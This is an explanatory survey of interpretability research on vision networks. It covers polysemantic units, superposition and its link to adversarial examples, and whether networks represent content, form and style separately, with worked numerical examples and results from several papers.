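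Unit 1 in the example takes negative values, which a unit in InceptionV1 cannot do after its ReLU. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained models with a ReLU on the hidden layer. With ten features and five units, many units stored a single feature when sparsity was low, and the units became more polysemantic as sparsity rose. Some models contained both single-feature and polysemantic units. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how far these results apply to real networks.

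### How much of a layer each feature gets

A feature can have its own dimension, share one, or be missing from the layer altogether. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explained these outcomes as the division of a limited resource. They defined the capacity of feature i as

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

Capacity is 1 for a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others, and it falls as interference grows. In the three-feature example, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. The three capacities add up to 2, the maximum for two units.

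The best allocation equalizes marginal benefit across the features that share dimensions, where marginal benefit is the reduction in loss from giving a feature slightly more capacity. If one of these features had a higher marginal benefit than another, moving capacity to it would lower the loss. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is still above the common level at a capacity of 1, and gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below that level even at a capacity of 0.

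Sharing also requires diminishing returns, so that each addition to a feature's capacity helps less than the one before. Otherwise it is best to represent some features fully and ignore the rest. Scherlis and colleagues found that returns diminish when features have high kurtosis, meaning they are usually close to zero but occasionally large, as sparse features tend to be.

They derived the exact allocation for a model that estimates a weighted sum of squared features, in which v_i is the importance of feature i and k is the kurtosis. For k above 3,

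C_i = ((k − 1)/(k − 3)) × (v_i/λ) − 2/(k − 3)

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. The number λ adjusts until the capacities add up to the number of units. Take k = 11, two units, and four features with importances of 1.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. Then λ is 1, and the capacities are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The most important feature gets its own dimension, the middle two share one, and the model ignores the last. With a kurtosis of 3 or less, sharing never occurs in this model, however many features there are.

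This calculation treats features as independent, so it can explain why moderately important features share a dimension but not why a cat feature would share one with a car feature. In experiments with correlated features by Elhage and colleagues, models tended to use perpendicular directions for features that occur together and interfering directions for features that rarely do. One experiment used six features in two groups of three, with the features in each group always appearing together. The models often paired each feature with one from the other group.

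If real networks behave in the same way, features from distant classes are the most natural candidates for sharing units. Fur, ears and eyes often appear in the same picture, so a network would benefit from storing them in separate units, whereas fur and car windows can share units with little interference. This depends on how often the features appear together, which is not quite the same as how distant they are in meaning. Deer and forests, for example, are very different things but often appear together, so a network that confused them would make errors on many photographs.

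### Mixing when there are units to spare

Both the toy model and the capacity calculation assume that units are scarce. But according to *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), Lecomte and colleagues showed that a network's initial weights can, by chance, produce polysemantic units even if the network has enough capacity for all its features.

Two features can end up in the same unit by chance, even when most units are free. As a simplified example, suppose that each of 100 features is stored in whichever of 1,000 units happened to respond to it most strongly before training. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a unit. About five pairs will share one, while more than 900 units remain free. If the sharing does little harm, training may never undo it.

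*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) gives related evidence that the starting point matters. Models whose constants were negative on average at the start of training ended up about as monosemantic as the best model trained with a penalty on activations, and had a lower loss. Unlike the penalty, the starting constants affect only which solution training reaches, not which solutions it rewards. At least some of the mixing in these models was therefore unnecessary for good performance.

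Scarcity and chance lead to different predictions about retraining a network and widening a layer. Chance collisions should join different pairs of features when training starts from different random weights, while correlations in the data should favor similar pairs each time. In the example above, doubling the number of units only halves the expected number of chance collisions, whereas scarcity gives no reason for sharing once every feature can have its own dimension. The car-to-dog circuit in a single trained network fits either explanation.

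### Polysemantic units without superposition

Superposition requires a layer to represent more features than it has dimensions, but a unit can be polysemantic even when its layer does not. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the directions of features rather than by the responses of units. The directions must overlap, and a single decoding method must be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

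One alternative is a rotation, as in the invented layer for photographed and sketched cats and cars. Its directions for content and style were perpendicular but did not line up with its two units. A network may even have a good reason to use such directions. To multiply two numbers x and y, for example, it can use the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

and compute x + y and x − y in separate units. Each unit depends on both inputs, but there are only two features in two dimensions. Rotating the axes would give each feature its own axis again, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.

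Some features may also be encoded nonlinearly rather than as directions. A weak activation in a given direction might indicate one property and a strong activation another. Researchers have found that scaling the activations of one layer in InceptionV1 can change what later layers represent. If every feature were a direction, scaling should make the features stronger or weaker without changing what they are. A unit in a nonlinear code could seem to respond to unrelated things because no single property matches its full range of activations.

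Finally, a network could assign an arbitrary pattern of activations to each item, much as a computer assigns binary numbers to files. Each unit would then respond to items that have nothing in common except a 1 in the same position of their codes. No one has shown that trained vision models work like this, and it seems most plausible when a network has to memorize unrelated examples. Such codes are still useful for understanding what a network gives up when it stores as many items as possible in a given number of units.

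### Thorpe's colored shapes

In 1989, Thorpe compared several ways in which neurons that are either on or off could represent colored shapes. Olah later illustrated his distinction between composition and superposition with these examples. With four colors and four shapes, three of the codes look like this:

| Code | Units | What one unit represents | Response to a green square |
|---|---|---|---|
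| Local | 16 | One colored shape | One unit |
| Compositional | 8 | One color or one shape | The units for green and square |
| Dense | 4 | Nothing recognizable on its own | One of 16 on/off patterns |

The local code uses the most units, but it can represent any set of objects at once. If a red circle and a blue square appear together, the units for those two objects turn on. The compositional code turns on the units for red, blue, circle and square, which is also its response to a red square with a blue circle.

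The compositional code has a "green" unit that works for every shape, so a later layer needs only one weight to use that color. In the local code, a later unit can detect green by adding the activations of four units, but the layer has no feature for green. Olah used this case to warn that a researcher may be able to calculate a property from a layer that does not represent it as a feature.

The dense code uses the fewest units, but a later unit that computes a weighted sum cannot in general pick out a color or a shape from it. The code also cannot naturally represent something in between, such as a purple square with rounded corners. Olah regards this code as the most extreme form of superposition, because each of the 16 colored shapes acts as a separate item that never combines with another. Someone who does not count arbitrary items as features would call it polysemantic without superposition.

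The trade-off between how many features a layer can store and how freely they can combine follows from counting patterns. A layer of m on/off units has 2^m patterns. If n yes/no features can combine freely, there are 2^n possible combinations, so n cannot be larger than m. If only one item can be present at a time, the layer can distinguish 2^m items. For example, four units are enough for four features that combine freely or for 16 items that never combine.

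A group of units can store more features when the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Twenty yes/no features that combine freely have 1,048,576 combinations. If no more than two are ever present at once, there are only 211 combinations (1 with no features, 20 with one and 190 with two), so eight on/off units, which have 256 patterns, can represent each combination with a different pattern.

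Thorpe's fourth code uses this room. Colors share one group of units and shapes share another. Green might turn on units A and B, and square units D and E. Unit A also helps represent other colors, so it is polysemantic, but A and B together mean green whatever the shape. Colors can share units because an object has only one color, while color and shape have separate units because an object has both.

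In a classifier, the same reasoning applies to parts and settings. InceptionV1 has to combine windows, cranes and water to recognize a fireboat, so storing those features in shared units would be risky. Sharing units between a car and a dog's head is less risky, because the model has much less need to represent both in the same place at the same time.

Even when there are enough patterns, a later layer may not be able to read them. Shi and colleagues report that for a single linear readout to work for every combination of features, the number of units must grow nearly with the square of the number of active features. A more complicated method, which searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations, can work with a number of units roughly proportional to the number of active features, apart from a logarithmic factor. How much superposition a layer can usefully hold therefore depends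 on what the rest of the network can compute.

### Estimating superposition in real networks

In the toy model, researchers know the features because they chose them. To estimate superposition in trained networks, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few learned directions. They calculated each latent's share p_i of the total activation over many examples, and then the effective number of features:

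F = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

Two latents with equal shares give F = 2. Shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give F = 2.83, slightly less than 3 because the latents are not equally active. Dividing F by the number of units gives ψ, and a value above 1 indicates superposition. In principle, ψ distinguishes superposition from a simple rotation, which makes units polysemantic without adding features.

In toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. In real networks, its accuracy is limited by the quality of the autoencoder. For instance, if an autoencoder splits one feature into several latents, F will be too high.

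Bereska and colleagues list other causes of polysemantic units, such as random noise during training, which can lead a network to store the same feature in several places. Dropout adds this kind of noise by switching off random units in each training step. In their measurements, dropout reduced superposition, although earlier work had linked it to more polysemantic units. The two findings are compatible because redundant copies of a feature leave less room for additional features.

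### Superposition and adversarial errors

An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. The change usually looks like noise, unlike a baseball pasted beside a whale. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition could contribute to such errors, because an attacker can affect one feature by slightly changing many others that interfere with it.

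In the toy model, overlap between features makes each feature's reading easier to change. If a feature has a direction of length 1 and overlaps with no other, the most efficient way to change its reading is to change the feature itself. If it overlaps with r others, each by an amount ε, a change of the same overall size spread across it and the others can move the reading √(1 + rε²) times as far, before the ReLU. With 800 overlaps of 0.1, this is three times as far. In the paper's experiments, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed. "Toy Models of Superposition" leaves open how far this explains adversarial examples in practice, since there are convincing explanations that do not involve superposition.

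Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition and vulnerability to adversarial examples affect each other, using toy models with 100 features and 20 units. Making the features sparser increased both superposition and vulnerability. Adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data, reduced both.

Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition directly in a real image network, so they compared ordinary ResNet18 networks with adversarially trained ones. Sparse autoencoders with the same number of active latents reconstructed the activations of the adversarially trained networks more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. This is plausible, but adversarial training might also make activations simpler, and so easier to reconstruct, without changing how many features overlap.

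In the last stage of ResNet18, ordinary images activated 126 autoencoder latents on average, measured on 100,000 images per condition. Images altered by a strong attack with many steps activated 351, and images altered by a weaker, single-step attack activated 128. The higher count under the strong attack would be expected if that attack used interference between many features. However, an autoencoder may also need more latents to describe any activations that differ greatly from the usual ones.

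Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They tested networks including ResNet-18 on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. As the networks became more robust, the effective number of features could rise if the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, but it fell with harder tasks or smaller networks. The ResNet-18 results on ImageNet, a hard task for a fairly small network, fit this pattern. But if a network can become more robust while storing more features per unit, the amount of superposition alone cannot determine its vulnerability.

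### Attacks on narrow vision transformers

The arrangement of the features may matter more than their number. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied this in the last step of a classifier, where the feature directions are known. The weights from the final hidden layer to class c form a direction w_c, and the overlap between two classes is the dot product of their directions. When there are more classes than units, some directions must overlap.

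They trained vision transformers with a narrow layer of m units just before the k class scores. For an attack that changes the answer from class s to class t, the weights predict a side effect on every other class c, proportional to w_c · (w_t − w_s). Stevinson and colleagues compared these predictions with how strongly the change in the pixels actually pushed each class score up or down. They left out s and t, which the attack targets directly. The average correlations were:

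| Dataset | One unit for every five classes | One unit per class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.33 |

One attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", consistent with the overlaps. The network with the narrowest layer was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, down from 89.3%. In a repeat of the experiment with ResNet-50, accuracy was more stable and narrower layers still showed more overlap.

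The effect also appeared in CIFAR-10 models without a deliberately narrow layer. In these models, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the effective number of dimensions in the activations from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and measured side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Stevinson and colleagues also built an artificial classification task in which they could calculate the correct answer after any change to the input. With one unit per class, all 1,000 attacks failed, because any change that altered the model's answer also altered the correct one. They concluded that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause adversarial errors, and that attacks on other networks may exploit different weaknesses.

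Class directions can overlap even when unrelated features do not share units. The pattern of overlaps was very similar across transformers trained from different random starting points, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99, and similar classes such as cats and dogs tended to lie closer together. Some of the overlap therefore probably reflects properties that the classes share. With two units for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the average overlap (the absolute cosine between directions) was 0.61, and much of it was unavoidable. With ten units, all ten directions could have been perpendicular, but the average overlap was still 0.12. This overlap could come entirely from shared parts, settings and shapes.

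## Whether form, content and style are represented separately

The content of a picture is what it depicts, such as a cat on a sofa. Its form is the shape and layout of the things in it, and its style is the medium, texture and palette. A network that represents these separately could combine what it learned about cats with what it learned about charcoal to recognize a cat in a charcoal drawing, even if all the cats in its training data were in photographs. Overlap between class directions does not show whether a network has separate, reusable representations of content, form and style.

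The boundaries between form, content and style are open to dispute. *SCAdapter* (2025), a method for transferring style between images, treats color as part of style and removes it before extracting content, although color helps to distinguish a lemon from a lime. Its list of styles includes cubism, which changes the shapes of objects, as well as winter, autumn and dusk, which many people would count as part of the scene. Form can belong to style, as when a caricature stretches a face for effect, or to content, as with the long neck that is part of what makes an animal a giraffe.

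### The additive model

The simplest model of separate factors adds them together:

f(content, style) = m + u_content + v_style

Here f is the list of activations for a picture, m is the average over all pictures, u_content is the shift due to the content, and v_style is the shift due to the style. No term depends on both content and style, so turning a photograph into a sketch must change the activations by the same amount whatever the picture shows.

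Suppose that a layer has two units with these activations:

| Picture | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, photograph | 1 | 0 |
| Cat, sketch | 1 | 2 |
| Dog, photograph | 4 | 0 |
| Dog, sketch (predicted) | 4 | 2 |
| Dog, sketch (actual) | 2 | 3 |

For the cat, going from photograph to sketch adds (0, 2). Adding the same change to the dog photograph predicts (4, 2) for the dog sketch. The network produces (2, 3), so the residual is (−2, 1). Its length, about 2.2, measures the entanglement and is slightly more than the length of the cat's change from photograph to sketch, which is 2.

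The error affects any later layer that has to tell cats from dogs. In photographs, the first unit has a value of 1 for a cat and 4 for a dog, so a sensible threshold is 2.5. The dog sketch has a value of 2, so the layer would classify it as a cat.

For the first section's two invented layers of cats and cars, the same calculation gives a residual of zero for the two mixed units and one of length 2 for the four monosemantic units.

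When all the combinations are available, researchers usually estimate the shifts from averages and report R², the share of the variation in the activations that the additive model explains. For the four actual pictures above, R² is 0.90. Fitting with averages spreads the mismatch evenly over the four pictures and leaves a residual of only (−0.5, 0.25) for the dog sketch. R² can therefore be high even when the model poorly predicts a combination that was left out.

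Tenenbaum and Freeman introduced the more general model from which this approach descends, in *Separating style and content with bilinear models* (2000). A bilinear model multiplies style numbers a_i by content numbers b_j:

y_k = Σ_ij w_ijk a_i b_j

In a bilinear model, the output is linear in the content when the style is fixed, and linear in the style when the content is fixed. The additive model is a special case in which the content and style lists each include a constant 1, and only products involving that constant have nonzero weights. A layer that multiplied one content number by one style number would leave a residual under the additive model, although a later layer could separate the two factors by taking logarithms. The residual therefore measures how entangled content and style are for a linear readout, and a nonlinear readout might still separate them.

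### What training can and cannot separate

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that a network cannot discover such factors from images alone without further assumptions about the model and the data.

Suppose that two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, generate the images, and that each follows a standard normal distribution. One might be the size of an object and the other the brightness of the paint. Now define

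y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and y₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The new variables are also independent and standard normal, but each depends on both size and brightness. A model that samples y₁ and y₂, converts them back to size and brightness, and renders the image produces the same images in the same proportions. Nobody can therefore tell from the images alone, however many there are, which pair is the true one. Locatello and colleagues showed that any set of two or more independent, continuous factors has infinitely many alternatives like this, in which every new variable depends on every old one.

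The theorem assumes independent factors and a learner that sees only images. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove it. The theorem doesn't cover what a network can learn from labels or related pairs of images, or with a design that favors certain solutions. It therefore doesn't apply directly to an ImageNet classifier, which is trained on labels that provide information about content.

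"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" reports results from more than 12,000 models, trained using six methods, six regularization strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. Well-disentangled models could not be reliably identified without labels for the true factors, and the study found no evidence that disentanglement reduced the number of examples needed for later tasks.

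Paired images supply some of the missing information. Many networks, including the DINO family, learn from two altered versions of each image, such as two crops with different colors. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, analyzed this practice. They defined content as whatever the alterations always leave unchanged and style as whatever they may change. In their main result, an encoder g minimizes

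E‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x))

where x and x′ are two versions of an image, E is the average over such pairs, and H is entropy, which is high when the outputs are spread out evenly. The first term pushes the two outputs together, which removes style. The second rewards the encoder for keeping different images apart, so it can't succeed by giving every image the same output.

They proved that the best possible encoder keeps all the content and none of the style, under these conditions:

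- a smooth, invertible function turns content and style into an image;
- the distribution of content and style is smooth and leaves no region of combinations empty;
- the alterations never change content, while each style variable sometimes changes, by amounts that cover a continuous range around its old value;
- the encoder's output has as many dimensions as there are content variables.

The proof allows content and style to depend on each other, which is an advance on assuming they are independent. But its second condition excludes training data in which whole regions of combinations are missing, and it assumes an ideal encoder with unlimited data. It also shows only that content can be recovered as a block, within which species and pose could still be mixed.

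In simulations with five content variables and five style variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues measured how well the learned content code predicted each group:

| Simulated data | R² for content | R² for style |
|---|---|---|
| Independent variables, all styles change | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Independent variables, each style changes with probability 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| As above, with dependence within each group | 0.98 | 0.37 |
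| As above, with style also depending on content | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The last row shows a weakness in a popular test of separation, in which researchers try to predict one factor from the code for another. If most of the sketches in a collection show buildings, even a perfect content code will predict style fairly well. In the third row, content and style are independent, so a pure content code would score about 0. The score of 0.37 suggests that the code still contained some information about style.

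Real alterations do not separate content from style as neatly as the theory requires. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained an encoder on rendered images of seven kinds of object, using small crops as the only alteration. A classifier using the encoder's code identified the object 14% of the time, which is chance, but background hue could be predicted perfectly from the same code. Two crops of one image usually share a background, so hue was enough to match them. When the researchers also distorted the colors, object accuracy rose to 100% and the R² for background hue fell to 0.02. By their definition, this changed background hue from content to style.

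### Spider-Man and the piggy bank

CLIP learned from images paired with captions, which often use the same word for a photograph and a drawing. This could encourage units that ignore style, and Goh, Olah and colleagues found some candidates in an early version of the model, reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). In its account of the work, OpenAI described a unit that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man, whether in costume or drawn.

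Spider-Man in costume and Spider-Man in a drawing are the same content in two styles, so the unit's response to both is evidence that it represents content separately from style. But it also responds to spiders, which are different content and are connected to the superhero by name. The unit seems to combine some independence from style with a union of associated contents, which makes it broader than InceptionV1's union units for dog heads.

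A unit can respond strongly to several styles and still be sensitive to style. In the additive model, a unit ignores style only if v_style = 0 for every style. A unit that gives 10 for a photograph and 6 for a drawing responds clearly to both, but its response still carries information about the medium.

The finance unit, number 1330, is a clearer case of association. It responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". By activating it, the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank. Piggy banks and dollar signs share a topic, but they are not the same object in two styles. Because the unit is linked to "piggy bank", the topic counted as evidence for the object. OpenAI warned that such units may "over-abstract" common patterns.

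OpenAI also reported three units that respond to art styles. These would be good candidates for separate style codes if each responds the same way to its style whatever the picture shows. A search of single units can miss information that a model represents, including style. CLIP often recognized photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco unit and suspected that a direction, or something more complicated, carried the information.

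### Extracting the style of an artwork

Later methods look for style in the whole list of activations. *SCAdapter* uses the additive idea directly. If one picture appears in many styles, averaging its CLIP activations should remove the style and leave the content. The method selects 5,000 photographic images and 5,000 paintings, generates versions of them in different styles, and adjusts CLIP's last visual projection to extract content, C(I). Style is then whatever remains:

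S(I) = CLIP(I) − C(I)

Subtraction guarantees that the two parts add up to the original, but the remainder, S, may not be pure style because it also includes anything that depends on a particular combination of content and style. In the cat-and-dog example, the average of the two dog pictures is (3, 1.5) and the average of the two cat pictures is (1, 1), so the extracted style of a sketch is (−1, 1.5) for the dog and (0, 1) for the cat. If the dog sketch matched the additive prediction, the extracted style would be (0, 1) for both.

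*StyleDecoupler* (2026) tries to isolate style by aligning DINOv2 with CLIP on 500,000 image-text pairs, then removing the DINOv2 component from CLIP's activations. The rationale is that CLIP represents both content and any style that people can describe in words, while DINO represents mainly content because it is trained to give the same output for altered versions of an image. The method works only to the extent that the two models represent the same content. If CLIP links "$$$" with piggy banks and DINOv2 does not, that link will remain after the subtraction and be mistaken for style. The subtraction may also remove some style, since DINOv2 has texture features, as Fel and colleagues found in their study of depth estimation.

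*SCFlow* (2025) trains a generative model to split CLIP-based codes into content and style. It reports that cats in many artistic styles give consistent content codes, and that a style code stays stable whether the picture shows cats or branches. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) reports that this separation is incomplete. For the ink-painting style "Sumi-e Painting", *SCFlow*'s style output still contained recognizable objects, while the newer method produced mainly brushwork and ink patterns. In crowded scenes, *SCFlow*'s content output also tended to keep the dominant or central object and lose others. Such examples show that content leaks into style codes, but they can't establish how much leaks on average.

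### Shape against texture

Texture is usually part of style and shape part of form, so a picture that combines the shape of one class with the texture of another might reveal which a classifier relies on. Geirhos and colleagues introduced this test, called cue conflict, in 2019. One of their images has the shape of a boat and the texture of a chair. The standard score is

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

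where N_shape is the number of images the network classifies by shape and N_texture the number it classifies by texture. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), ordinary networks such as ResNet-50 favor the texture on 70–80% of trials.

The shape bias score leaves out every image that the network labels as neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose one network labels 30 of 1,000 images by shape and 70 by texture, while another labels 240 by shape and 560 by texture. Both have a shape bias of 0.3, but the first network's label matched neither cue for 900 images.

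A bigger problem is that the "texture" in the images also carries color and local shape, including contours and parts of silhouettes, as *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also shows images in which structure from the texture class remains visible. A network that recognizes a chair leg in the chair "texture" applied to a boat would count as texture-biased, although it used shape.

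Background texture also affects the shape-bias score. *Visual Anagrams* tested networks on a version of the images with the conflicting texture masked outside the object. This masking raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylized images had raised it on the standard test. Some of the apparent benefit of stylized training may therefore come from ignoring the background rather than from recognizing shape better.

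These criticisms weaken the earlier conclusion that networks use texture instead of shape, and they also apply to claims that newer networks use shape more. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, changes the sequence of images a network learns from and measures the result with the same ratio of shape to texture decisions.

Even a perfect cue-conflict test would measure whether a network relies more on shape or texture to classify images, not whether it represents them separately. A network could have independent codes for shape and texture but give texture twice as much weight as shape in its class scores. Changing those weights would change its shape bias without altering the codes.

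### Combinations missing from training

A separate code for "sketch" must be active for sketches of cats, cars and everything else. Reuse across distant classes is therefore necessary for separate factors, but not sufficient. In the cat-and-dog example, the second unit rises from 0 to 2 when the cat becomes a sketch and from 0 to 3 when the dog does. It looks like a general sketch unit, yet the sketched dog is mistaken for a cat because the first unit changes only for the dog. A polysemantic unit also responds to several classes without representing any factor they share. Success on combinations absent from training is a stronger test, because the network cannot have learned them one by one.

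Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what the activations must look like for a network to pass. They assumed a fixed encoder and a linear readout for each concept, such as cat or dog, and photograph or sketch, trained by gradient descent. Their argument has three premises:

- *Divisibility*: for each combination of concepts, there is some list of activations that the readouts assign to it.
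- *Transferability*: readouts trained on any permitted set of combinations classify all the combinations correctly.
- *Stability*: readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every image.

For concepts with two values each, they proved that the activations must then be additive and the shifts for different concepts must be orthogonal (at right angles). The proof covers training sets that contain one combination plus every combination that differs from it in one concept, and training sets that contain just over half of all combinations. With two concepts, both kinds of set contain three of the four combinations, as in the cat-and-dog example.

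On linearly separable data, gradient descent approaches the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two groups. If the training set lacks the dog sketch, the boundary between cats and dogs is where the first unit's activation is 2.5, so the dog sketch at (2, 3) falls on the cat side. If the training set instead lacks the dog photograph, the boundary is the line where the two activations sum to 4. The dog photograph at (4, 0) lies on that line, so the readout can't classify it. The two training sets also give different boundaries, which violates stability.

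Additivity alone would not solve the problem. Suppose a cat photograph is at (0, 0), a dog photograph is at (3, 0), and the sketch shift is (−2, 1) for both animals. The dog sketch is then at (1, 1), and the additive residual is zero. But without the dog sketch in training, the widest-margin boundary is at 1.5 on the first unit, so the dog sketch is again classified as a cat. A better boundary exists, since adding the first activation to twice the second gives 0 for both cats and 3 for both dogs, but nothing in the three training pictures would lead gradient descent to it. The dog sketch would be classified correctly if the sketch shift were at right angles to the difference between cat and dog.

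Uselis and colleagues also proved that linear readouts for k concepts need at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has. Superposition does not lower this limit, because the concepts have to combine freely.

They measured how close trained networks come to this ideal, using the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families and several datasets with systematically varied images. After they discarded activations that the readouts did not use, the additive model had an R² of about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Shifts for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.53 to 0.55, where 1 means the same direction. Shifts for different concepts had a similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, much closer to orthogonal (0) than the 0.32 in an untrained network.

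Networks with a higher R² also classified more unseen combinations correctly when the readouts had learned from 10% of the combinations. This supports the theory, but a generally better network might do well on both measures for other reasons. The unseen combinations were new to the readouts, but the encoders had learned from huge collections of images and may have already seen them. The stability premise is also very demanding, and Uselis and colleagues called it an idealization, so a network that usually generalizes need not have exactly this geometry.

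### Which color belongs to which shape

Like Thorpe's compositional code, additive codes record which colors and shapes are present in a picture of several objects, but not which color goes with which shape. Representing which properties belong together is called binding.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that CLIP stores information about combinations such as "red square" beyond what it stores about "red" and "square" separately. They modeled the activations for a scene of two objects as the sum of two object vectors, and estimated each vector by averaging the activations over scenes containing that object. On one set of rendered images, this explained 84% of the variation when they took the objects' positions into account, while a sum of separate concept vectors explained 71%. Subtracting the concept vectors reduced a classifier's accuracy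 on individual concepts from 94% to 5%, but its accuracy on whole objects only from 96% to 85%.

CLIP seems to store each object in its own way. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's activations from a list of the concepts in the scene, then tested them on objects with new combinations of concepts. Classifiers could read the individual concepts from the predicted activations with over 80% accuracy once training covered more than 30% of the objects. For whole objects in CLIP's image activations, accuracy never exceeded 20%. This may explain why CLIP struggles to match scenes containing new combinations with captions, since its image and text encoders share no rule for representing objects that neither has seen.

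Multiplication can provide such a rule. If red and square have the value 1, and blue and circle have the value −1, each object's score is the product of its two values, and a scene's score is the sum of its objects' scores. A red square and a blue circle score 1 + 1 = 2, while a blue square and a red circle score −1 − 1 = −2. When Uselis and colleagues trained their own models on artificial scenes, some learned to bind concepts in objects they had never seen. With 400 possible objects, this took training on about half of them. With 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share used in training rose from 30% to 40%. Across about 500 models, those that generalized better also had activations that more closely fitted a formula with products of concepts.

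This does not necessarily contradict the case for additive codes, which concerns reading out each concept by itself. An additive part of the code can record which concepts are present, while a multiplicative part records which ones belong together. But a model can pass the test for separate concepts and still fail the test for binding, as CLIP does.

### Attributes that give away the object

Compositional zero-shot learning applies the test to ordinary photographs. A model might train on red apples and green bananas, then have to recognize a green apple. Some systems have one branch for attributes and another for objects, which should keep the two factors apart. He, Li and Chen (2026), in *FlowComposer*, checked this in a CLIP-based system called Troika by using each branch's features to predict the other branch's labels. The accuracies, averaged over classes, were:

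| Dataset | Object from attribute features | Object by chance | Object from object features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | 3.87% | 0.47% | 45.2% |
| UT-Zappos | 14.9% | 8.14% | 63.2% |
| C-GQA | 2.36% | 0.05% | 17.3% |

Object features also predicted attributes above chance, at 6.3% against 1.13% on MIT-States. He and colleagues concluded that the features remained entangled. The attribute branch carries information about objects, but far less than the object branch does.

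Some of this information would be present even if attributes and objects were represented completely separately, because they occur together unevenly. The MIT-States test set has 800 pairs made from 115 attributes, or about seven objects per attribute. If the pairs were equally common, someone who knew only the attribute could guess the object correctly about one time in seven. A stricter test would use images in which every attribute occurs equally often with every object.

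Partial separation still improves performance. When He and colleagues removed the part of Troika that separates the branches, its overall score for seen and unseen combinations fell from 22.1 to 20.4 on MIT-States and from 41.8 to 37.5 on UT-Zappos. Their own system uses the leaked information as an extra training signal, which raised the scores further, so leakage between factors can be useful even when it is evidence against clean separation.

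### Generating what training left out

Generative models can also be tested on new combinations of factors, which they have to produce. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, trained several image generators on some combinations and asked them to generate the others. For simple shapes with three two-valued factors, they used classifiers to check whether each generated image had all the requested properties. The hardest requests differed from every training combination in at least two factors.

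The training objective made a large difference. MaskGIT, which predicts entries from a fixed list of visual codes, did poorly on these requests. Replacing its discrete predictions with continuous ones, as in GIVT, improved results substantially. Changing to a diffusion objective brought a smaller improvement. How the model first compressed its images made little difference by the end of training. Farid and colleagues suggested that continuous objectives make it easier to keep the factors in separate parts of the representation, but said current tools could not confirm this.

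Generalization also depended on complete descriptions during training. It typically failed when the researchers randomly left each factor out of the description 10% of the time, even though the final requests were complete. When a factor is missing, the model has to infer it from the image. Locatello and colleagues showed that this kind of problem can't be solved without further assumptions.

Adding a continuous objective to MaskGIT partly repaired its ability to generalize. Farid and colleagues identified the neurons that most influenced each combination and counted how many each pair of combinations shared. The added objective reduced this overlap, particularly for pairs with no factor in common, such as a red circle and a blue square. A separate code for red should make red circles share neurons with red squares, but not with blue squares. Better generalization here accompanied less reuse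 between unrelated combinations, although some of the neurons they still shared may serve a purpose common to all images, such as drawing an outline.

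## What a unit's responses reveal

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run many images through the network and look at the ones that activate it most strongly. If they all show windows, the unit is probably a window detector. If some show cat faces and others show car fronts, as with unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1, it may be polysemantic.

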